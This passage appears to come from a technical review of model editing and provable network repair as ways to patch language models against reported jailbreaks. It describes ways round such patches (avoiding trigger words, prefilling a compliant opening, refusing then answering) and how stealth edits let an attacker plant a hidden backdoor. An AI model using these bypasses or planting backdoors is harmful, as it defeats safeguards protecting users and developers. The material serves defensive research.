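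Certificates can also prove that a patch won't change the answer to a harmless input, if the input's certified radius is larger than the patch. But the attack's changes to the weights were far larger than the typical certified radius, so certificates couldn't have guaranteed the same answers for the other images. Large language models have many more layers than these small classifiers, so the same method would probably give bounds too close to zero to be useful.

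### ROME and AlphaEdit

Model editing applies the constrained problem to a single layer of a language model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to change one fact at a time. For example, ROME can make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

Meng and colleagues first looked for the part of the model that recalls such facts. They added noise to the representation of the subject ("Space Needle"), which usually made the answer wrong, and then restored individual internal states to see which ones brought back the correct answer. The most influential early states were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, and the feed-forward networks there contributed most of the effect. Each of these networks has two main weight matrices. The first produces a vector k, which Meng and colleagues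 call a key, and the second, W, turns it into a value v = Wk.

ROME then makes the edit in three steps:

1. Run the model on the subject after about 50 short random prefixes and average the resulting keys. This gives k\*.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model produce the new answer, while keeping its predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to the original.
3. Change W so that it maps k\* to v\* exactly, with as little disturbance as possible to the values of ordinary keys.

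The third step has a closed-form solution. If C is the matrix KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from Wikipedia text, the new matrix is

W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)·k\*).

When C is the identity matrix, this is the minimum-norm formula from the linear example, with a vector of scores instead of a single score. Otherwise, C⁻¹ makes the change smaller along directions that ordinary keys use heavily. ROME therefore enforces the new answer exactly but only approximately preserves the outputs for other inputs.

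*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives priority to the protected inputs. It stacks the keys of protected facts in a matrix K₀ and restricts the weight change Δ to the null space of K₀, so that ΔK₀ = 0. The edited layer then gives exactly the same output for every protected key. Among these changes, AlphaEdit looks for one that brings the edited fact close to its target, though a penalty on the size of the change can leave it slightly short.

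The two-feature example shows how the methods differ. Suppose ROME's C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so ordinary keys use the first direction much more than the second, and AlphaEdit's K₀ contains only (1, 0).

| Rule | Δ | Norm | New score of s (target −1) | Change in protected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | (−0.36, −0.48) | 0.60 | −1 | −0.36 |
| ROME | (−0.06, −0.71) | 0.71 | −1 | −0.06 |
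| AlphaEdit | (0, −0.71) | 0.71 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Both conditions exact | (0, −0.75) | 0.75 | −1 | 0 |

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that a single objective covers both ROME-type and AlphaEdit-type edits. The objective is the squared error on new facts, multiplied by λ₁, plus the squared error on protected facts, multiplied by λ₂. The solution becomes a ROME-type edit as λ₁ grows without limit, and an AlphaEdit-type edit as λ₂ does.

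AlphaEdit's locality guarantee is only approximate in practice. Fang and colleagues represent the model's knowledge with 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, far more than the number of entries in a key. The keys for these facts will usually span almost every direction, and an exact patch is then impossible. The method therefore treats a direction as free if the protected keys have only small components along it, with an eigenvalue of KₒKₒᵀ below 0.01. As a result, the outputs for protected keys change slightly, and the proof doesn't cover facts outside the sample.

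### From editing facts to stopping jailbreaks

*DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of edit to defend deployed models. GPT-4 picks out the harmful words in a request, such as "bomb". The method averages their keys over five sentences and finds a value that makes the model refuse the harmful request but still answer "What is a bomb?" much as before. It then writes this association between key and value into two layers.

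On Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, both small models from 2023, DELMAN greatly reduced the success rates of two automatic prompt searches and one rewriting attack, in many cases to zero. Vicuna's score on a general conversation test rose slightly, from 6.77 to 6.84. This protection has been tested but not proven. The edit targets the harmful word, not the adversarial suffix, so an attacker may be able to avoid it by describing a bomb without using the word "bomb".

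A developer could instead build the key from the suffix, averaged over many requests. The edited matrix Ŵ would then satisfy Ŵk\* = v\* only for the average key k\*. For any other key k, the edit adds a fraction (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) of the full correction. If the suffix produces a rather different key after some requests, the correction may be too weak to stop the reply. A harmless prompt with a similar key also receives part of the correction. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) object to ROME because each edit affects the internal representation of every input. They propose a detector neuron that stays almost inactive unless the features closely match those of the chosen prompt.

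### How reliable are these edits?

Early papers reported success rates close to 100%, but later work found that the tests were too easy. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) corrected models' wrong answers one edit at a time, then let the models answer freely. Six methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama-2-7B, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. ROME did better than most, with 59% on Llama-2-7B, 56% on Mistral-7B and 69% on Llama-3-8B.

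Most of the gap came from two testing practices. Earlier tests fed the model the correct answer token by token, so one mistake couldn't lead to another, and they cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. An edited model could therefore give the right answer, continue with a wrong one and still pass. A test of a jailbreak patch could similarly count a reply as safe when it opens with a refusal but then gives the harmful instructions. Yang and colleagues also found that putting task instructions before the question lowered scores, even under the lenient scoring. ROME's score on Llama-3-8B fell from 98.5% to 93.0%, and that of GRACE, a method that stores edits in a separate lookup table, fell from 99.8% to 41.2%.

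Editing may also attach the new answer to a few words regardless of the sentence's meaning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, taught models statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", then had them complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On one standard dataset, Llama-3-8B still gave the edited answer 67% to 77% of the time, depending on which of nine editing methods they used. They argue that the editing objective rewards any shortcut that produces the target, because it includes no examples where the target would be wrong.

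The size of this effect varies a lot. On another dataset, the same model gave the edited answer to negated questions only 4% to 8% of the time, so the claim that all methods collapse on all datasets is too strong. The explanation is still plausible, and it applies directly to patches. An edit that links a suffix to refusal may also make the model refuse a researcher who asks what the suffix is, unless the objective includes such questions, as DELMAN's does.

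How well the method works may also depend on the model's architecture. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores on the original models and got 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B, but only 45% on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward network, which may break the assumption that an edit simply adds to the model's internal state. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that is weaker evidence because the test barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones even before editing.

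These figures all come from small open models and mostly from factual edits. Long runs of edits do further damage. *ALOE* (2026) reports that ROME lost almost all its efficacy on one benchmark in runs of up to 1,301 edits.

### Why a small norm doesn't guarantee a small effect

A patch with a small norm can still change much of the model's behaviour. In the table above, the smallest change disturbs the protected prompt the most. A patch's effect on another input depends on how the patch lines up with that input's features and how close the input is to a threshold. In the linear example, a harmless prompt with features (1, 1.5) has a score of 0.5. The patch of norm 0.6 lowers the score to −0.58, so the model starts refusing the prompt.

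The attack on the digit classifier had a similar side effect. It changed no weight in the last layer by more than 0.073 and was designed to preserve the other answers, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 94.3%.

The norm of a weight change also depends on how the network stores its function. In the two-weight network, replacing the weights (1, 1) with (10, 0.1) leaves every output unchanged, although the norm of this change is about 9. Lowering w₂ by 0.15 from the new weights brings the score to −1, whereas the original weights needed a change of norm 1.41. ReLU networks allow the same kind of rescaling between layers. A developer who wants a patch with few side effects should therefore minimise the change in outputs on ordinary text, as ROME is designed to do within one layer, and treat the norm of the weight change as a rough guide at best.

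## What can be proved about a repaired network?

The minimum-norm formula is exact for a linear score but only approximate for a neural network, so a patch computed from it may fail. In provable repair, the developer writes the required output as inequalities that the new weights must satisfy, and a solver looks for weights that satisfy all of them. If it finds some, the repaired network is guaranteed to give the required output on every input the inequalities cover. If it finds none, some methods prove that no repair of the kind they search for exists, but others may have missed one.

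Most of this research comes from Aditya Thakur's group at the University of California, Davis, and concerns image classifiers and a small network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The required output is easy to specify for an image classifier. For example, the score for "squirrel" must exceed the score for every other label.

### How a repair becomes a linear program

Finding a repair is NP-hard even when the developer may change only one layer of a ReLU network, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. One exact solver ran for several days on the aircraft network and could repair only three inputs. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, the problem is hard because each weight affects both the size of a ReLU unit's output and which inputs turn the unit on.

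Their method separates these effects by running two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps the old weights and only determines which units are on. The value copy computes the output, and each of its units is on exactly when the matching unit in the activation copy is on. The copies start with the same weights, so together they behave like the original network. The repair then changes one layer of the value copy.

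Such a change can't switch any unit on or off. For a given input, the layers after the edited one only multiply by fixed weights and add, so the output is a linear function of the edited weights. The gradient formula is now exact for a change of any size.

The example network from the previous section shows how this works. For positive x, its output is −max(x, 0) + max(x − 1, 0), which is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose the output has to lie between −1 and −0.8 at the first input and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Let a and b be the changes to the two units' weights, and c the change to the second unit's constant. The new outputs are

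- −0.5 − 0.5a at x = 0.5;
- −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c at x = 1.5.

A linear program finds the smallest total change that puts both outputs in range: a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0. The outputs are then −0.8 and −0.2. The same weights would fail in an ordinary network because they would also switch on the second unit at x = 0.5, making the output about −0.73.

The method also handles smooth activation functions. The value copy replaces each function with its tangent line at the point the activation copy reached, so the output is still linear in the edited weights.

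Sotoudeh and Thakur proved that, for a finite list of inputs and a chosen layer of the value copy, the algorithm either returns the smallest change to that layer that works or shows that none exists. They measure the size of a change by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest single change. If no change to the chosen layer works, editing another layer might still work.

The repaired network can also behave in ways the original couldn't. In the example, its output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 as x passes 1, whereas the original network's output has no jumps.

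### From single inputs to whole regions

Sotoudeh and Thakur also repair regions that contain infinitely many inputs. A ReLU network divides the input space into linear regions. Within each region, the same units are on and the output is a linear function of the input. A linear function takes its highest and lowest values at the corners of a region, so if the corners satisfy the inequalities, every point between them does too. Since the activation copy keeps the boundaries in place, the developer can list all the corners in advance and treat them as ordinary inputs to repair.

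Suppose the example network's output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The corners are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Lowering the first unit's weight by 0.2 is enough to meet the requirement.

The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur could list the regions only along a line through a large network's input space, or across a flat slice of a medium-sized network's input space.

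A test of pointwise repair used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with about 728,000 weights that got only 18.6% of 752 difficult photos right. Editing any one of seven layers made the network classify all 752 correctly. For two other layers the algorithm proved that no repair existed, and for one it ran out of time. The best repair took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning also got all 752 right, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by at least 13.4 points and took more than an hour.

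One experiment repaired a digit classifier with 88,010 weights along 100 lines, each running from a clean image to a foggy version of it. Editing the last layer took 18 seconds. It raised accuracy on foggy digits in general from 19.5% to 65.5% and lowered accuracy on clean digits by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did better on both measures, reaching 79.5% on foggy digits and losing 3.2 points on clean ones, but it guaranteed nothing about the infinitely many images along each line. With poorly chosen settings, it lost 31 points on clean digits.

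The aircraft network has five inputs, too many to list all its regions, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten two-dimensional slices of one safety rule. The repair took 21 seconds and introduced no errors in 5,466 situations that the network had handled correctly. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside the slices. The other 290 remained because the guarantee covers only the slices.

### REASSURE

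A small weight change can still alter outputs everywhere. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, therefore leave the old weights alone. Their method, REASSURE, adds a patch network h to the original network f, so the repaired output is f(x) + h(x). It builds the patch in four steps:

1. Find the linear region A that contains the bad input.
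2. Solve a linear program for a correction p(x) = cx + d that brings every output in A into the permitted range, keeping the largest correction as small as possible.
3. Build a support network g that equals 1 throughout A and falls to 0 outside it. A number γ sets how steeply it falls.
4. Combine them as h = max(p + Kg − K, 0) − max(−p + Kg − K, 0), where K is at least as large as p ever gets.

Inside A, g is 1 and the formula reduces to h = p. Where g is 0, both terms are 0 and the original output is unchanged.

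In Fu and Li's example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 must keep its output between 0 and 2. In one region the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which ranges from 0 to 3. Subtracting a third of the output throughout the region brings that range to 0 to 2. Fu and Li's own correction, −½x₁ − ½x₂, fixes the high outputs but lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3, below the allowed minimum.

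They state four main theorems about the method:

- Soundness: the repaired network meets the requirement throughout the patched regions.
- Completeness: the method can find a patch for any bad input.
- Limited side effects: regions that don't touch A keep exactly their old outputs, and neighbouring regions that met the requirement still meet it.
- Incremental repair: a later patch can't undo an earlier one.

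All four assume a network made of linear pieces and a requirement that linear inequalities can express. The last two also need γ to be large enough. Fu and Li prove that a large enough value exists, but leave finding a lower limit to future work. Close to A, the theorem guarantees only the stated requirement, so outputs there may change in ways the requirement doesn't cover.

In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) dispute that REASSURE is sound and complete when different inputs have different requirements. If two inputs in one region have contradictory requirements, REASSURE returns a faulty network instead of reporting the conflict. On the border between two patched regions, the output may satisfy neither region's requirement. The objection seems right, because Fu and Li's proofs use a single requirement for all regions. It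 doesn't affect the repair of a single input, where Tao and colleagues agree that REASSURE always works.

One of Fu and Li's experiments resembles removing backdoor triggers. It used a digit classifier that had been watermarked by training it to give chosen answers to a set of random images. REASSURE removed 100 of these watermarks and left accuracy at 96.8%. An earlier method, which looks for the smallest change to the output layer's weights, also removed them all, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 87.5% after one removal and to 5.1% after 100.

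Tao and colleagues used REASSURE to repair 100 foggy digits in each of three small classifiers. The repairs didn't lower accuracy on clean digits or raise it on 9,000 other foggy digits. A lookup table containing the 100 images and their correct labels achieved the same result in under a second, while REASSURE took between eight minutes and more than four hours. When they patched 500 regions of another digit classifier, it grew from 150,210 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to process one image. For a single known input, then, REASSURE does roughly the same job as a blocklist but takes much more computation.

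### Repair inside the original architecture

A developer who publishes a model's weights has another reason to avoid these two designs. REASSURE's repaired model contains the whole original network, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's contains it as the activation copy. Anyone who downloads either repaired model can remove the additions and run the original network.

Tao and colleagues' method, APRNN, produces an ordinary network with the same shape as the original. APRNN adds inequalities that force each ReLU unit to be on or off, matching its state for a reference input. While these hold, the output is linear in one layer's weights and in the biases (the constants added at each unit) of that layer and all later ones. The inequalities also exclude some repairs that would have worked, so failing to find a repair doesn't prove that none exists.

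To repair a region, APRNN first changes the weights so that the network is linear across the entire region, then applies the requirement at the region's corners. This avoids listing the network's linear regions. Tao and colleagues divided the aircraft network's entire valid input space into 27,600 pieces and repaired all of them in 102 seconds. The repaired network provably obeys all five of its safety rules on every valid input.

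That success depends on the network having only five inputs. A box in five dimensions has 32 corners, but in 50 dimensions it has about 10¹⁵.

A later method, PREPARED, uses upper and lower limits on every unit's output instead of corners. Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, write these limits as formulas in the unknown new weights. For example, if an input x lies between 2 and 3, then wx is at most the larger of 2w and 3w, so an upper limit v only has to satisfy v ≥ 2w and v ≥ 3w, which are both linear. The method carries such limits through the network and requires the final ones to lie inside the permitted range.

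In later layers, the limits on the inputs are also unknown, and multiplying them by unknown weights would no longer be linear, so PREPARED keeps those weights fixed and adjusts only the biases. The computed limits can be wider than the network's real range of outputs, so PREPARED may also miss a repair that exists. In practice, it solved all 423 single-property problems drawn from a 2022 verification competition, each within 45 seconds. It also solved 62 of 66 problems in which a network had to satisfy all its properties at once.

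### Repairing transformers

Language models are transformers, which use attention layers to combine information from different positions in the input. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur note that earlier methods that keep the architecture cannot repair the inner layers of an image transformer. Their own method edits only the last layer, which is linear. They noticed that the linear program used to compute the edit needs to change only the weights for labels that occur among the inputs being repaired. Restricting the program to those weights let them repair 2,000 photos, whereas the standard program ran out of memory beyond 700.

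Tao and Thakur applied PREPARED to a 12-layer BERT, a language model that classified sentences as positive or negative. The classification had to stay correct even if every number representing the sentence changed by up to 0.0001. PREPARED guaranteed this for all 66 test sentences, but 60 of them met this requirement before the edit. Replacing a word usually changes these numbers by much more than 0.0001, so the guarantee almost certainly covers no other sentence.

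The table compares some of the larger repairs. The accuracy losses come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little.

| Source | Network | Inputs repaired | Accuracy lost (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | SqueezeNet, 0.7 million weights | 752 photos | 5.3 | 8 minutes |
| Fu and Li | AlexNet variant, 60 million | 50 photos | 1.8 | not stated |
| Tao and colleagues | VGG19, 144 million | 50 photos | 0.7 | 61 minutes |
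| Tao and Thakur | image classifier, 17 million | 50 photos, each with a small box around it | 4.0 | 88 seconds |
| Tao and Thakur | BERT, 12 layers | 66 sentences, each with a tiny box around it | 0.6 | 16 minutes |
| Nawas and colleagues | ViT-B/16, about 86 million | 2,000 photos | 0.1 | 24 minutes |

More recently, Tao and Thakur (2025) enforced exact constraints on larger language models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*. The constraints apply to Integrated Gradients, which measure how much each part of an input contributed to the output. A guarantee about those contributions doesn't by itself determine what the model writes.

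### A guaranteed refusal to one prompt

Pointwise repair should carry over to a chatbot for the exact-input target. The developer picks a fixed refusal, say 20 tokens long including the marker that ends the reply. At temperature 0, the model gives exactly this reply if each refusal token scores highest given the prompt and the refusal tokens before it. The repair therefore involves 20 inputs, each with a required label, as a repair on 20 photos would.

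This looks computationally feasible even for a large model. Suppose the last layer has 4,096 features and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Editing the whole layer would involve about 410 million unknown weights. Nawas and colleagues' shortcut changes only the weights of tokens in the refusal, which leaves at most 82,000 unknowns. A solution will almost always exist, because 20 feature vectors with 4,096 entries each are very unlikely to be linearly dependent.

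In practice, the guarantee requires the model to use separate weights for reading tokens and scoring them. Some models use the same weights for both, so the repair would also alter the features it relies on. The margin must also exceed the hardware's rounding errors.

A larger margin extends the guarantee to random sampling. If each refusal token's score is at least 18.5 higher than every other token's, then at temperature 1 each refusal token has a probability of at least 99.9%, and the complete refusal has a probability of about 98%. The larger margin requires a larger patch, which raises the scores of the same refusal tokens after other prompts with similar features. The linear program keeps the weight change small but doesn't guarantee that those prompts get the same answers as before.

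### Why the broader targets are harder

The theorems about linear regions don't apply to most current language models, because attention and smooth activation functions leave no linear regions to repair. They would help little even in a ReLU model, because prompts are discrete and the region around one prompt's numerical representation would probably contain no other prompt. REASSURE's failure to improve any other foggy digits suggests the same.

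By its size formula, REASSURE would also add about 3.6 trillion parameters for a 50-token prompt in a ReLU network with the dimensions of Llama-2-7B, more than 500 times as many as the model has. Fu and Li can shrink the patch by removing redundant constraints or by attaching it to a later layer. In their AlexNet test, attaching it to a later layer cut it to 0.1% of its full size. But the locality guarantee then applies to the features at that layer, where quite different prompts may have similar features.

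For the neighbourhood target, listing every variant and repairing each one would take too long. Nawas and colleagues' repair handles about 1.4 inputs per second, so repairing all 1.9 trillion suffixes appended to just one request would take about 43,000 years.

PREPARED could cover them without a list if its box contained the representation of every vocabulary token at the changed positions. Such a box would be far larger than the one in the BERT test, so the computed limits would probably be too wide for any repair to pass.

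The any-context target is even harder because every token around the suffix can vary. The requirement also has to be more complicated than refusing every prompt in the region, because some prompts that contain the suffix are harmless.

| Result | Main condition | Target reached in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise repair | a finite list of inputs | exact input |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur's region repair | a network made of linear pieces, and regions of one or two dimensions | none in current models |
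| REASSURE | a network made of linear pieces, and a large enough γ | exact input, for a ReLU model |
| APRNN's region repair | activation functions with linear pieces, and few enough corners to list | none in current models |
| PREPARED | limits tight enough to fit the permitted range | exact input; neighbourhood only if the box contains the altered tokens |

None of these theorems meets the any-context or attack-class target for a large language model. The repaired aircraft network resists adaptive attackers, but only because its guarantee covers every possible input.

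### Is it enough to control the first few tokens?

All of these methods need a formal requirement for the output, and Tao and Thakur give chatbot safety properties as an example of something hard to define.

A developer might avoid the problem by requiring only that the reply start with a refusal. This is a simple condition on token scores, and a model that begins "I can't help with that" usually doesn't go on to give the instructions. The condition also makes region repair easier, because the proof only has to cover the first few steps of the reply.

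However, a proof that the model opens with a refusal wouldn't cover the rest of its reply. The model can refuse and then answer anyway, perhaps by presenting the answer as fiction. Requiring the complete refusal and its end marker prevents this, but then every prompt in the region, including the harmless ones, must get the same fixed reply.

An attacker may also be able to skip the controlled tokens. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can write the opening of its reply, for example "Sure, here is how", and let the model continue. The theorem would still be true, since the model would have refused if it had written the first tokens itself, but the attacker could get the harmful answer anyway.

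## Can a patch leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone?

Provable repair guarantees new answers on the repaired inputs, but it usually changes weights that the model also uses for other inputs. A corrector leaves those weights unchanged and adds a detector for the known error, along with a replacement output to use when the detector fires. The model otherwise behaves as before, so the patch affects other behaviour only when the detector fires by mistake.

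Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, proposed correctors for systems that are too expensive to retrain. Each corrector has a detector that receives a list of numbers describing the situation, which can include the system's input, internal signals and output. The detector is a linear test that multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. A formula gives the weights directly, so one example of the error is enough and no training loop is needed. The original system stays intact, and the developer can undo the correction by removing the detector.

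### Why one linear test can isolate one point

On a sheet of paper, no straight line can separate a point in the middle of a cluster from all the others. In high dimensions, hardly any random points are in the middle. A disc of radius 0.8 covers 64% of a disc of radius 1, but in 50 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.8 contains only 0.8⁵⁰, or 0.0014%, of the volume of a ball of radius 1.

Suppose the error x is a random point in the 50-dimensional unit ball and lies more than 0.8 from the centre. A cut perpendicular to the direction of x, 0.8 from the centre towards x, separates off a cap that contains x. This cap fits inside half a ball of radius 0.6, so it holds at most 0.6⁵⁰/2, or about 4 × 10⁻¹², of the unit ball's volume. Even with a billion other random points, the chance that any of them falls in the cap is at most about 0.4%.

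This argument gives the first stochastic separation theorem. Let x and M other points be independent and uniformly distributed in the n-dimensional unit ball. For any ε between 0 and 1, one linear test separates x from all the others with probability at least

(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)(1 − ρⁿ/2)ᴹ, where ρ = √(1 − (1 − ε)²).

The first factor is the chance that x lies close enough to the surface, and the second is a lower bound on the chance that the cap contains no other point. With n = 50, ε = 0.2 and a billion points, the result is 99.6%.

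The points don't need to be uniformly distributed. When Gorban and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a normal distribution, a simple linear test isolated about 16% of them in 10 dimensions, 77% in 20 and 98% in 30.

*General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin, 2020) lets the other points lie anywhere in the ball. Only the error has to be random, and its distribution must not concentrate too much probability in a small volume. Each other point then rules out only a small ball of positions for the error. In one example, a random error in n dimensions is separable with 99% probability from any set of up to 0.01 × 1.2ⁿ points, which is about 828,000 points when n is 100 and 68 trillion when n is 200.

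For language models, it is more convenient to work with vectors of length 1, because many models rescale their features to a fixed length. If two such vectors point in independent random directions in d dimensions, the chance that their inner product exceeds t is at most exp(−dt²/2). Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, give the version that also counts large negative products, which has an extra factor of 2. A detector with t = 0.5 has these limits:

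| Dimension d | Bound on the chance of a false activation | False activations in a million prompts, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.082 | 82,000 |
| 50 | 0.0019 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 |
| 200 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00001 |

The bound is loose, and the true figure for d = 50 is closer to 90 in a million. But the features of real prompts don't point in random directions. A model may use 4,096 numbers per feature vector while ordinary text varies mostly along a few dozen directions, and the smaller number is the one that matters.

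### Correcting a pedestrian detector

Gorban and colleagues tested correctors on a neural network that detected pedestrians in images but sometimes reported one where there was none. The corrector applied a linear test to 4,096 numbers from a late layer and cancelled any report that the test flagged as false.

The simplest test points straight at the error, as in the unit-ball theorem. It removed each false alarm but also cancelled about 2.1% of 114,000 correct detections. The theorem's assumptions didn't hold, because the features varied far more in some directions than in others. One standard method estimated that only 13 directions were important, and another estimated 45.

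Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that compensates for this uneven variation, worked much better. Using 50 directions, it removed each of 25 randomly chosen false alarms, one at a time, without losing any of the 114,000 correct detections. A single test for 25 false alarms at once needed more than 87 directions to avoid losing correct detections.

Results on new videos were mixed. Each video had its own corrector, a linear classifier trained to recognise that video's false alarms. In one video, the corrector removed all 31 false alarms and lost one of 490 correct detections. In another, it removed all nine false alarms but lost 118 of 4,288 correct detections. Losing 118 correct detections to remove nine false alarms is a bad result for a system meant to notice pedestrians, and it shows how much the theorem depends on the shape of the data.

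### Stealth edits

Sutton and colleagues built such a detector into language models. They designed their method, stealth editing, to correct false statements, but a developer could use the same steps to make a model refuse a reported jailbreak:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the feature vector at its last token, as it enters a chosen layer. Rescale this vector to length 1 and call it τ.
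2. Find the hidden unit in that layer with the smallest incoming weights. Overwrite it with a detector that fires when the inner product of the current features with τ exceeds 1 − θ.
3. Use gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model give the desired reply, and store it in the unit's outgoing weights.

The detector's usual setting is θ = 0.005, so it fires only if the features point within 5.7° of τ. The unit is scaled so that its input is 50 for an exact match and about −9,950 for a perpendicular vector. The activation function turns large negative inputs into almost exactly zero, so the stored output has no effect on most other prompts.

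This edit overwrites an existing unit. To avoid that, the developer can insert a "jet-pack" block, a small extra layer with one detector per edit. The block first subtracts the average features of ordinary text, which spreads prompts out in more directions and makes the detectors more selective. The developer can delete any edit by removing its row and column of weights.

A jet-pack is small compared with the patches REASSURE would need. In a model with 4,096 features, each jet-pack edit adds 8,193 parameters, so ten thousand edits would add about 82 million, or about 1% of the size of Llama 3 8B.

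### The selectivity theorem

Sutton and colleagues prove a limit on false activations. Suppose τ is fixed and other prompts come at random from a distribution D. The detector then fires with probability at most 2^(−(1 + n)/2), where n is the intrinsic dimension of the prompts' features. They define n by how often two random prompts have similar features:

n = −1 − log₂ P(x·y ≥ 1 − 4θ + 2θ²).

Here x and y are the feature vectors of two independent prompts from D. Substituting this definition into the bound shows that the chance of a false activation is at most the square root of the chance that two random prompts meet a threshold of similarity. With θ = 0.005, they meet it when the inner product of their feature vectors is at least 0.98.

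If two prompts activate the detector, each lies within 5.7° of τ, so they lie within 11.5° of each other. The chance that both activate it therefore can't exceed the chance that two prompts are that close. Since the chance that both activate it is the square of the chance that one does, if one pair in a million is that close, at most one prompt in a thousand activates the detector.

For a middle layer of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model with 4,096 features, the intrinsic dimension was only 16.7 even after the jet-pack's centring. The bound on false activations is therefore about 0.22%, or 2,200 per million prompts.

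A direct test can give a better bound than the theorem. With 10,000 edits in place, none of the detectors fired on a sample of about 19,500 Wikipedia texts, so the chance that any of them fires on such a text is below about 0.015%, with 95% confidence. Adding up 10,000 separate bounds from the theorem would give a useless total above 100%. The theorem is more useful for choosing where to place an edit, since intrinsic dimension is low in early layers and usually highest about halfway through the model.

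### How well stealth edits work

The experiments used Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, which has a different architecture from the other two. This is how the models performed with 10,000 factual corrections in one jet-pack:

| Model | Edits that worked | Other factual prompts that activated a detector | Rise in perplexity on other factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
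| GPT-J | 100% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| Mamba 1.4B | 100% | 0.06% | 0.00% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, here the original model's own replies. A single stealth edit without a jet-pack raised it by 0.07% on Llama 3, compared with 3.6% for a single ROME edit. GPT-J's scores on several general benchmarks hardly changed after such an edit. The largest change was a drop from 48.9% to 48.4% on a small science test, and Sutton and colleagues saw the same drop when they merely switched off the sacrificed unit.

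These side effects are very small, but the success rates need some caution. The jet-pack contained only edits for which gradient descent had already found an output that worked on its own. The desired text was usually a short fact, such as the name of a language. An edit counted as successful if the reply began with the right token and contained that text, so a reply that refuses and then complies would also pass.

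An attacker with access to the weights can use the same technique to plant a backdoor, choosing both the prompt that triggers it and the reply. Because the edit affects little else, the backdoor is hard to find by testing. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the models easiest to correct this way are also the easiest to attack.

### GRACE and its adjustable radius

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) stores edits in a lookup table attached to one layer of the model and leaves all weights unchanged. Each entry contains the feature vector of a prompt the model answered wrongly (the key), a replacement output for the layer, and a radius. If the current features fall within the radius of the nearest key, the layer returns the stored output. Otherwise it computes its usual output.

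For vectors of length 1, this test is equivalent to the stealth-edit detector, because an inner product of 1 − θ corresponds to a distance of √(2θ). A threshold of θ = 0.005 therefore gives a radius of 0.1.

GRACE adjusts its radii as new errors arrive. If an error falls near an existing key and needs the same answer, the radius grows to include it. If it needs a different answer, GRACE adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between them. In one test, this let 137 keys hold 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model. The model scored 0.96 on the corrected questions, and its score on its original task fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. But another model, which classified US Supreme Court documents, fell from 99% to 81% accuracy on older cases after 381 edits.

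The growth rule could make jailbreak patches spread to harmless prompts, because nearly all of these patches need the same answer, a refusal. Several reports about similar prompts would keep widening one key's radius. Harmless prompts have no entries in the table, so the radius would not shrink when it began to cover them. A developer could prevent some of this spread by adding nearby harmless prompts to the table with their original replies.

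GRACE has also done less well in some later tests on models that read both images and text. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that its accuracy looked fairly stable over 250 edits, mainly because unrelated answers stayed the same, but more of the edits failed. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) found that both the edits and locality got worse in a medical model as the number of edits rose to 200.

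### Random prompts and chosen prompts

The theorems make different assumptions about what is random:

| Source | The known error | The other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gorban and colleagues | random, uniform in a ball | random, from the same distribution |
| Grechuk and colleagues | random, not too concentrated | any finite set in the ball |
| Sutton and colleagues | fixed | random, from any distribution |

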